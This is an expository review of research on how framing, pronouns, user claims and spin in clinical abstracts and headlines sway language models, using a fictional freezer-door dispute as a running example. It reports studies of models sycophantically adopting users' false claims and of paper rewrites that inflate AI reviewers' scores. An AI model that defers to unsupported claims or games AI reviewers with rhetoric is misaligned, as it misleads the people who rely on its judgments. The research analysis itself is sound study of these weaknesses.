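Geng and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by giving four models 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from each of four books. With the two conservative books, *The Conservative Mind* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, the share of changed answers generally rose as the models read more. With the two progressive books, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, most shifts appeared early, and a model that hadn't shifted by then usually didn't shift even after reading much more.

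The rising curves don't isolate the effect of length, because 80,000 tokens of Kirk contain far more conservative argument than 5,000 do. Geng and colleagues had also chosen books that produced visible shifts. A better test would add 75,000 tokens of neutral text to 5,000 tokens of Kirk. If this shifted the model as much as 80,000 tokens of Kirk, length would be the likely cause.

Some other results suggest that length isn't the main cause. GPT-5 changed one of its 51 answers after reading Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and 16 after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. Both texts are conservative, and both reach or come close to the 80,000-word limit. The results probably differ because *Mandate for Leadership* makes detailed proposals about current American policy, the subject of the survey, while Burke wrote about France in 1790.

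In a further test, Geng and colleagues used six of the texts and ten of the survey topics. They identified the sentences most closely related to each topic, then either hid those sentences or gave the model only those. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic.

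But Grok 4 changed 76.7% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, and 90% after reading 50, so most of the effect didn't require a long text. These rates, which cover ten topics, are much higher than those for all 51 questions, which suggests that Grok 4's answers on the ten topics were unusually easy to change.

Grok 4's results count against viewpoint as the whole explanation. Excerpts from the progressive texts changed 63% to 73% of its answers on these topics, and each question had only two possible answers. If Grok 4 started from the same answers each time, conservative and progressive excerpts must often have moved it to the same new answer. The politics of the excerpts can't explain that, but instability or the presence of any political text in the input might.

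### Changes that order and length can't explain

Some experiments change a model's conclusion while keeping the order and length of the text almost exactly the same. When Farzi and colleagues replaced a username with "Me" on the Wikipedia talk pages, every comment stayed in the same place, but the models assigned blame differently.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives similar examples from online comments. Models flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" as toxic but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Changing "you" to "they" also removed the flag from "I recommend you also read this awesome article". No human rater had called any of the original comments toxic. An insult aimed at the reader can reasonably seem worse than one about somebody else, but this hardly applies to a reading recommendation. Position can't explain these results, though the examples were selected and so don't show how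 often the pronoun matters.

Position could still explain part of the effect in experiments that rewrite whole documents, because a retelling can move a fact or shorten the account of it. In the fish case, an experimenter could test this with four reports, using Haas's and Pruitt's wording in each of the two orders. If the verdict changed with whether the alarm came first or last, but not with the wording, Haas's "carelessly" would have had no effect.

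## Whether training for human approval is the cause

The test may instead show that the verdict changes with Haas's wording, regardless of the order of the facts. The first two views would both predict this. One is that preference training has made the model agree with the person it is talking to, which favors Haas because she is that person. The other is that the model treats "carelessly" as information and would do so whoever sent the report.

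The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter adds a claim to the prompt and varies the details:

| Change to the prompt | If approval drives the effect | If in-context updating drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user makes the claim | Little effect | Still an effect |
| The source seems more reliable | Little difference | Larger effect |
| The user and a better source disagree | The user wins | The better source wins |
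| The user will not see the answer | Smaller effect | No difference |

The answer matters to the insurance clerk, who has no stake in the quarrel. If training for approval is the cause, the clerk gets a fair reading because the person asking is neutral. If the model is instead updating on what it reads, Haas's framing influences it no matter who asks.

But training for approval could also have left models with a general habit of accepting claims in the prompt. That habit would look like updating in every row of the table, even though preference training had created it. The table therefore tests what drives a finished model's answers, but finding out where the tendency came from requires comparing models before and after training.

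### False claims from users, friends and textbooks

The experiments in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) cover every row. They used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The experimenters took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible. The source of the endorsement was the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a standard textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

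Claims from every type of source changed some answers. Credible outside sources changed far more answers than the user did, and the user changed more than a friend or stranger without credentials did. In a separate test, the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and the models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

The lookup tool's result was among the most influential claims, and a user who merely reported that the tool had returned an answer moved most models nearly as much. The user is the speaker both in that report and in "I believe the answer is C", so a model that agreed only to gain approval would have the same reason to agree with each. The two statements differ in the support they give for the answer.

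The experimenters also had the user endorse one wrong option and an outside source endorse another. They swapped the options and the order of the two statements to balance them. When a model changed its answer, it followed the more trustworthy source more often than it followed the user, in many cases by a large margin.

A model that follows a textbook to a wrong answer hasn't necessarily failed, because textbooks are usually right. The researchers judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, the problem is how much models change their answers for a user who offers no support.

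### Hiding the answer from the user

For the last row of the table, the experimenters told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. The experimenters also verified that the models understood who would see the answer, partly with a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user received the answer.

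This result counts against the idea that models work out whose approval is at stake each time they answer, but preference training could still have made agreeing with users a habit. A trained habit needn't depend on who will see the answer. A chat model will probably stay polite in a private test, and it could go on agreeing with users there for the same reason. The evidence is also weaker because the prompt in both conditions said that only factual correctness counted towards the score, so pleasing the user had no stated reward even when the user could see the answer.

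### The cost of a stubborn model

The models differed widely in how easily they changed their answers. In one comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for these the added claim endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%.

Neither model was good at telling corrections from false claims in this test, at least when the source was credible. Half the suggestions were corrections, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the corrections from credible sources. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the corrections, but also at least 96% of the false claims. Opus 5 looks much better if we only measure sycophancy, because that leaves out the corrections it rejected.

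Instructions to be less agreeable had a similar side effect. When the experimenters added system messages that warned the models about deferring to users and didn't mention other sources, the models became less likely to adopt suggestions from both the user and credible sources. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models, and 0.90 for two small open ones, where the experimenters also tried altering the models' internal activity).

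So in the clerk's case, an instruction to be sceptical of Haas might also make the model discount the depot's alarm log. Anyone testing such an instruction needs to check that the model still accepts good evidence as well as resisting unsupported claims.

### Removing a thousand weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The experimenters set some of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to zero to test whether deferring to users and learning from other sources depend on the same ones.

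For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given in to a user's false suggestion or unfounded doubt. They then estimated what removing each weight *w* would do to those responses:

predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The loss ℓ is lower when the model is more likely to give the response, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. A large positive score marks a weight that helps the model give in. Out of billions of weights, the experimenters protected those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. They used no examples with outside sources.

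On new questions with the same kinds of prompts, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Most scores for reading, knowledge and coding stayed close to their original values. But the models also responded less to reliable sources, as their average movement towards a claim shows (in log odds):

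| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced movement towards reliable corrections by 53% and towards the user's false claims by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%. So it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy in Llama, but did the opposite in Qwen.

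The experimenters then repeated the selection using claims from reliable sources instead of users. About 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a selection based on recalling facts overlapped with the original by about 1%.

The overlap is good evidence that the two behaviors share some machinery, though most of the selected weights were not shared. It doesn't show where that machinery came from. Both models had already been trained from base models into chat models, and a tendency learned during that training could produce the same overlap. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts with users and the prompts with sources all name an answer option, so weights that help a model detect a named option could appear in both sets. A control prompt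 that mentioned an option without endorsing or doubting it would help rule this out.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

The user's advantage over an ordinary third party fits the approval account better than the other results do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in *When Truth Is Overridden*, which tested seven older models, most with around 7 billion parameters. When a user wrote "I believe the right answer is B" and B was wrong, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Random guessing among four options would match the user 25% of the time.

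All seven models agreed more with claims such as "I am a professor in computer science, and I believe..." than with versions about another professor ("they believe"), by 13.6% on average. Because "I" refers to the user and "they" refers to someone else, this comparison changes the speaker's role as well as the grammar.

At least two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, are base models that never had preference training, so it can't be the only source of the difference between "I" and "they". Small base models do poorly on exam questions and may just repeat a recent letter from the prompt, but that wouldn't explain why "I" worked better.

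Wang and colleagues also examined the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B by converting the model's internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. Neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. From about layer 16 to layer 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it did. "I believe" and "they believe" had similar effects until about layer 24, after which "I believe" changed the internal state more.

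In a test for a causal effect, copying the state at layer 32 from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. This result isn't very informative, because layer 32 is the last layer and replacing its state is close to replacing the answer.

One of Wang and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the newer study. Agreement changed by at most 4.4% in any model when users claimed to be experts rather than beginners, and the internal states for different levels of expertise were nearly the same. The difference can't be due only to newer models, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both studies, and in the pruning experiment they moved further for reliable sources than for users. A more likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' users vouched for themselves, while the prompts in the pruning experiment described the sources as reliable.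 Anyone can claim to be a professor, so a model that ignores the claim isn't obviously making a mistake.

First-person narration can also affect a model's answers when the story doesn't state an opinion about the question. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) exposed models to negative narratives, including accounts of homicide, before testing their moral judgments. First-person narratives reduced accuracy more than third-person descriptions with the same meaning. Training for human approval is a less natural explanation here, because a story about a killing doesn't indicate which answer the user wants.

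### Judging an argument as its target or as an observer

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, varied the model's role and kept the narrator's grammar the same. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their mind. From this they built 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, read the original post and one reply at a time. In one condition, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the other, it played an observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

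All eight models reported fewer changes of mind as observers than as the poster. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer, when the true figure was 50%. None of the models was good at the task. In the poster's role, they were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, not much better than chance.

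Chen and colleagues connect the result with sycophancy, because a model playing the poster must answer someone arguing with it directly. But predicting a stranger's reaction is also a different task from giving one's own. Most replies on a forum like this presumably fail to change the poster's mind, so an observer who expects failure is guessing sensibly. If sycophancy is the explanation, the model is yielding to the challenger despite having been given the narrator's side, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply sided with whoever tells the story.

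In the study, longer original posts were also harder to overturn. This association was more than three times as strong for models playing the poster as for the human posters, but it weakened a lot when the models were observers. It is only a correlation, but it suggests that a narrator who writes more may be harder to argue against when the model has been told to take the narrator's place.

### What preference training adds

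In the usual form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then pushed towards answers with high predicted scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process increases agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealized model, each answer receives a weight of e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training. It follows that:

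odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If preference training doubles the odds that a model agrees with a false belief, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 2% of the time. Preference training therefore amplifies an existing tendency to agree and has little effect where the model was nearly certain to correct the user.

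Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it for each question, and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Although the reward favored correction on most questions, the one preference-trained model they tested was still more sycophantic overall than its earlier version.

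Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness. But they also point out that raters can reward agreement without wanting flattery, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the wrong answer because it looks right.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of five small models, counting how often a misleading cue made a model switch from the right answer to the wrong one the cue suggested. Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a chat model, and three other families showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, switching 5,580 times as a base model and about 3,680 times as a chat model, possibly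 because its developers had used chat models to write and filter some of its initial training text.

These are raw counts, and a model can only lose an answer it first got right, so a base model that handled the chat-style prompts badly would also have a low count. Even so, the gap is large enough that later training probably causes much of the effect. The gap doesn't show that training for approval is responsible, because chat models learn from example conversations as well as from people's preferences. Many of the cues also weren't opinions. The chat models followed wrong answers that the prompt falsely presented as their own, and they followed mislabelled examples, though copying those wouldn't obviously win anyone's approval.

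These results make approval a poor explanation of what changes a finished model's answers to factual questions, but preference training could still be a source of its general tendency to be swayed. Extending Shapira and colleagues' reward test to outside sources could help settle this. If reward models also score answers higher for accepting a textbook's false claim, preference training could have produced deference to every kind of source, and the two accounts would be compatible. Yang and colleagues' base models accepted a poster's premise before they learned to offer sympathy, which suggests that part of the tendency comes before both stages of chat training.

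### Disputes without an answer key

Two differences between a physics question and the quarrel over the fish could matter here. The model can often answer the physics question correctly on its own, but Haas is its main source for what happened at her depot. Haas also has a stake in the verdict, while the professor has nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments steered models' answers to divisive yes/no questions towards the side they argued for, and that the content of the arguments consistently explained the shift. This fits the updating account, but the paper studied arguments rather than adverbs.

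When a question has no right answer, researchers often look for inconsistency, as with the paired forum posts that tell a quarrel from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats clearing both people as a sign of inconsistent moral judgment. Clearing both isn't always inconsistent, since it can be reasonable to conclude that neither person did anything wrong.

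The pruning experiment gives the most direct reason for caution. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also reports tests of the altered models on requests for advice and on moral disputes. Removing the 1,000 weights barely changed how often the models accepted a user's framing of an open-ended problem (97% to 96% in Llama, 98% to 99% in Qwen). The share of moral judgments that reversed under pressure from the user fell only from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen. Accepting Haas's account of what the dispute is about may therefore depend largely on different mechanisms from accepting a false answer in an exam.

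## Whether recognising a slanted text protects a model from it

The clerk could also ask the chatbot whether Haas's report is slanted. If the chatbot says yes and points to "carelessly", it might disregard that word when the clerk then asks who was at fault, or it might blame Pruitt as readily as before.

Medical abstracts are useful for testing this because they usually give a trial's results alongside an interpretation of them. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin and 30 matched versions without it. Researchers wrote the matched versions by hand for an earlier study of clinicians. Each trial had at least 100 patients and found no statistically significant benefit from the treatment on its main outcomes, but the original abstract overstated the benefit. Both versions hid the drug names,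 and their lengths differed by no more than 25 words.

### Two abstracts of one trial

One of the trials compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. Its main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. Treatment A was "as effective as" comparator B in the original abstract and "not more effective than" comparator B in the rewritten version.

Both versions give the same hazard ratio of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14. This means the cancer progressed at 92% of the rate in the comparison group. The interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher, so the trial didn't show whether A was better or worse than B.

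The two descriptions are compatible, since a treatment exactly as effective as another is not more effective, but "as effective as" sounds like a success and "not more effective" sounds like a failure. Neither quite matches the result, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two treatments are equal, and the interval is consistent with A being better.

The rewrite also changed which facts the text included. It added the share of patients who had died (35.4% with A and 33.5% with B) and the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly between the two. It left out the median duration of response, which was 19.0 months with A and 10.8 with B, and the share of patients who had benefited clinically, which was slightly higher with A. A careful reader could therefore rate A somewhat lower after reading the rewrite, even if the wording had no effect.

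### Detecting spin and resisting it

In one test, the models were given a short definition of spin and classified each abstract as containing it or not. They were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Some models gave the same answer for every abstract, and models with extra medical training did no better than general open ones.

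A fuller explanation of spin may help a model recognise it. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories. The model classified 60 abstracts from the same earlier study correctly 95.8% of the time.

In a separate test, Yun and colleagues asked the models five questions about each abstract, one at a time, to be answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions covered whether treatment A would benefit patients, how rigorous and important the study was, whether the model was interested in reading the full article, and whether another trial would be interesting.

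The models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin. All 22 models showed a larger difference than the 0.71 points found among clinicians in the earlier study. The differences ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, though both models sometimes failed to give a usable number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect at detecting spin, but its rating still rose by 2.50 points.

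So the ability to detect spin did not protect these models from it. But the rating prompt didn't mention spin, and the test shows only that the models didn't use this ability unprompted. They may have missed the spin while rating the treatment, rather than noticed it and followed it anyway.

### Comparing models with people

The human figure comes from a study in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract. Those who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 on average, compared with 2.9 for those who read one without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.07 to 1.35 points, so its exact size is uncertain, but most of the models' differences were well above that range.

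Spin also made the clinicians rate the trials as less rigorous (4.5 instead of 5.1) and made them more interested in reading the full article (5.1 instead of 4.3). They may have sensed that something was wrong and wanted to check. The models generally didn't lower their ratings for rigor as much.

These clinicians ran trials, wrote about them or reviewed grants, so they were better prepared than most readers to resist spin. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, tested 900 members of an online health community, most of them patients. Each read one news story about a drug, with or without spin. Spin raised ratings of the drug's benefit by 1.7 points in stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 in stories about early trials without randomization and 2.3 in stories about late-stage randomized trials.

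Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.50 points is close to that last figure. The comparison is rough, because the patients read news stories instead of abstracts, and the versions without spin also contained added warnings, including one that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cells are approved for patients. Still, the patients' results suggest that the better models in 2024 may have been about as easy to sway as ordinary readers, though much easier to sway than experts.

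### Plain-language summaries

Patients may never see the abstract if a chatbot explains it to them. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarize each abstract for a fifth grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B then rated the treatments from the summaries alone.

Summaries of the abstracts with spin raised the three models' benefit ratings by 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points respectively, compared with 2.50, 3.57 and 4.40 when the models read the abstracts themselves. Summarizing removed almost none of the effect. Models can add their own framing when they summarize, but the same models summarized both versions, so the difference must come from the abstracts.

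In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarized a trial in children with leukemia. According to its summary of the original, survival was about the same in both groups, but girls who got the treatment did better than boys, and the treatment was "a good thing for survival". According to its summary of the rewrite, the treatment wasn't better than the regular medicine. A parent could take much more hope from the first summary. But Yun and colleagues didn't test the summaries on people, so the size of the effect on parents is unknown.

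### Prompts that reduce the effect

If the models could detect spin but weren't using that ability, a prompt might get them to use it. Yun and colleagues tried three prompts, each of which defined spin and told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract containing it. The first also correctly stated whether the abstract contained spin. The second gave the model's own answer from the detection test, which could be wrong. The third asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply.

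The remaining differences in rated benefit, in points, were:

| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

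Asking the model to detect spin and then rate the treatment worked best, and it helped even models that were poor at detection. If the benefit came from recognising spin, a correct label should have helped at least as much as the model's own judgment. The position of the instruction may have contributed, because the call for scepticism came right before the abstract in the combined prompt and earlier in the other two.

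A smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model interpreted the trial better. A model could subtract a few points whenever an abstract was labelled "contains spin", without using the hazard ratio. AlpaCare 7B seems to have overcorrected, since with the combined prompt it rated treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract contained spin.

General scepticism can also lower ratings that didn't need lowering. In one example, from a cervical screening trial, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the abstract with spin, but also from 3 to 2 for the one without. None of the 30 trials had found a significant benefit on its main outcome, so the experiment can't show whether these prompts would make a model undervalue a treatment that works. Adding successful trials, with and without exaggerated abstracts, would test this.

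The results were also weaker outside cancer research. Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. Ratings of benefit differed by an average of 1.99 points between the original and rewritten abstracts. The correct label reduced the difference to 1.05, but the model's own label left it at 2.00. The models detected spin only 60% of the time on these abstracts, so many of their labels were wrong. GPT-4o may also have left some spin in the rewrites, which would lower both the measured detection rate and the difference in ratings.

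### Evidence from newer models

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the benefit ratings on models from 2026. The closest test used a simpler question. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time. When Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the outcome, the models' answers matched the edited version in 96% to 99% of cases.

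These models are clearly good at finding a trial's main result. But Windisch didn't select the trials for spin, and a model could correctly answer that a trial had failed and still rate the treatment too highly. The edits also reversed the outcome in both the results and the conclusions, so a model that relied on the stated conclusion without checking the results would have scored just as well.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with slanted questions instead of slanted abstracts. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fixed set of trial abstracts and asked positive or negative questions about the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared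 with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question. The slant added only about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24% that occurred without it, although the effect grew in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view.

Current models are still uneven at recognising slanted text. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether models can find wording in news articles that triggers cognitive biases in readers. On eight of its biases, models including Claude Opus 4.8 came close to human agreement on whether an article contained a trigger, but reached only about a third of human agreement on where the trigger was. They also overused labels for biases with obvious cues. Given ten examples, they found negativity bias in an average of 39 articles, compared with 23 in the human labels. A model that classifies Haas's report as slanted may therefore be unable to identify which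 words to discount.

### Missing facts and underweighted facts

A model may follow a slanted text because it lacks the facts that would correct the slant, or because it has those facts and gives them too little weight. More information should fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Trial conclusions are a clear example of text that leaves out facts. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used the same 250 trials as Windisch. They asked three OpenAI models whether each trial had met its main goal, first from the conclusions alone and later from the title and full abstract. The strongest model, o1, was right 92% of the time with the conclusions and 97% with the title and full abstract.

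Given only the conclusions, o1 classified ten failed trials as successful. It corrected all ten when given the full abstract. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another didn't distinguish main from secondary outcomes. The other two correctly named the better treatment, but o1 apparently failed to identify it as the control.

*Outcome switching* is a form of spin in which researchers change which outcome they present as the main one. To detect it, a model has to compare the planned outcome with the reported one. An abstract can leave out the planned outcome, and a model can't recover it by reading the wording more closely. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, gave small open models pairs of planned and reported outcomes, such as "pain severity and knee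 range of motion" and "pain". A majority vote of three of the models correctly judged whether the outcomes matched in 90% of 2,496 pairs. Always answering that they differed would have been correct for about 79%.

The full article may also be more cautious than its abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of claims in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

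The breast cancer abstracts look more like a case of underweighting, because both versions included the hazard ratio and its interval. However, the model had to rate whether A would benefit patients, which the hazard ratio alone doesn't settle. A drug that works about as well as an existing one could help patients who can't tolerate the existing one. An experimenter could identify underweighting more reliably by asking the same model whether the trial met its main goal and how beneficial the treatment is. If the model answered that the trial had missed its goal but still rated the treatment much higher after reading the version with spin, missing facts would be an unlikely explanation.

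### Headlines with and without the article

News headlines allow a direct test of how much of a slant's effect comes from missing facts, because the experimenter can supply or withhold the article. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Chinese news. They first rated the framing of 63,926 headlines published between January and September 2026 by three outlets. The share with strong framing, such as suspense, threat or several devices at once, ranged from 6.8% at Xinhua to 17.2% at Jingchu Net. By topic, the share was highest for health news, at 25.2%.

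Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: one neutral, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive framing and one in the passive voice. They also used 29 pairs of existing headlines, with one neutral and one manipulative headline in each pair. Four current Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on five-point scales.

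The table shows how the ratings changed compared with the neutral headline, and how much of the severity effect disappeared when the models also had the article:

| Model | Severity, emotional headline | Severity, positive headline | Severity effect removed by article | Misleadingness, existing pairs | Severity, existing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% | +1.32 | +0.19 |
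| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% | +0.76 | +0.54 |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% | +0.59 | +0.39 |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% | +0.97 | +0.32 |

All four models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the neutral ones, yet still judged the events to be more severe when they read the emotional versions. These 2026 models were therefore influenced by slant they had recognised, as were the older models that read medical abstracts.

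Recognising the slant may have helped a little. With the existing pairs, DeepSeek had the largest difference in misleadingness and the smallest in severity, and LongCat had the second largest and second smallest. But Dots and MiMo did not fit this pattern, and four models are too few to establish a relationship.

The models also rated passive headlines as less misleading than neutral ones. They could be missing a form of slant, since a passive headline can leave out who was responsible. "The freezer door was left open" sounds more neutral than "Pruitt left the freezer door open", but it protects Pruitt from blame.

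The article weakened the headline's effect by a statistically significant amount, but some effect remained in every model. If the percentages apply equally to the emotional headlines, the remaining shift was between about 0.16 and 0.35 points. Zhou and Zhang gave no confidence intervals for the remaining effect, so part of it could be chance.

Most of the original effect was therefore probably due to missing facts. A model given only a headline can reasonably treat an alarming one as weak evidence of a serious event, but the headline should add almost nothing once the model has the article. The remaining effect suggests that the model gave the article too little weight, although the headline's position could also have contributed if it came before the article. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so they differed from the neutral headlines in more than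 tone.

A longer document from the same narrator may not help the way the article did. If Haas sent the clerk ten more pages, the chatbot would have more facts but also more of her framing. The depot's alarm log would be a better addition, because it would supply facts without Haas's interpretation.

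## Whether an author's framing changes AI reviews of full papers

Research papers mix facts and framing, as ten more pages from Haas would. The authors report what they did, but they also argue that it matters and choose how prominently to mention its limits. They have a stake in the verdict, as Haas does, but they have to print their evidence. The insurance clerk can't check who left the freezer door open, whereas a reviewer can check the claim that a method beats its rivals against a table a few pages later.

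Peer review also separates the narrator, who is the paper's author, from the user, which is the conference. A conference that asks a model to assess a submission doesn't particularly want a high score, so favoring the user can't explain a bias towards the author. The question also matters in practice because AAAI, a large AI conference, tried out model-written reviews in its official process for 2026, as Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) note in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*.

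### Six kinds of reframing

The broadest controlled test is *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). It used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, with 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. The researchers removed the authors' names and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each paper in full. In 2,880 rewrites, the models changed one of six aspects of the presentation in one of two directions, such as stating the paper's novelty assertively or cautiously. In another 1,200, they pushed all six aspects in the positive direction at once, some over several rounds, for a total of 4,080 rewrites.

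Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) scored every version separately on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score for the rewrites that changed one aspect:

| Aspect of the presentation | Positive version | Negative version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
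| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claimed scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. The largest gaps came from how the authors described the value of their work, and for novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. A score of 6 or more counts as a weak acceptance. Papers reached that score 13 percentage points more often when the rewrite emphasized the evidence than when it played the evidence down. The difference was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope.

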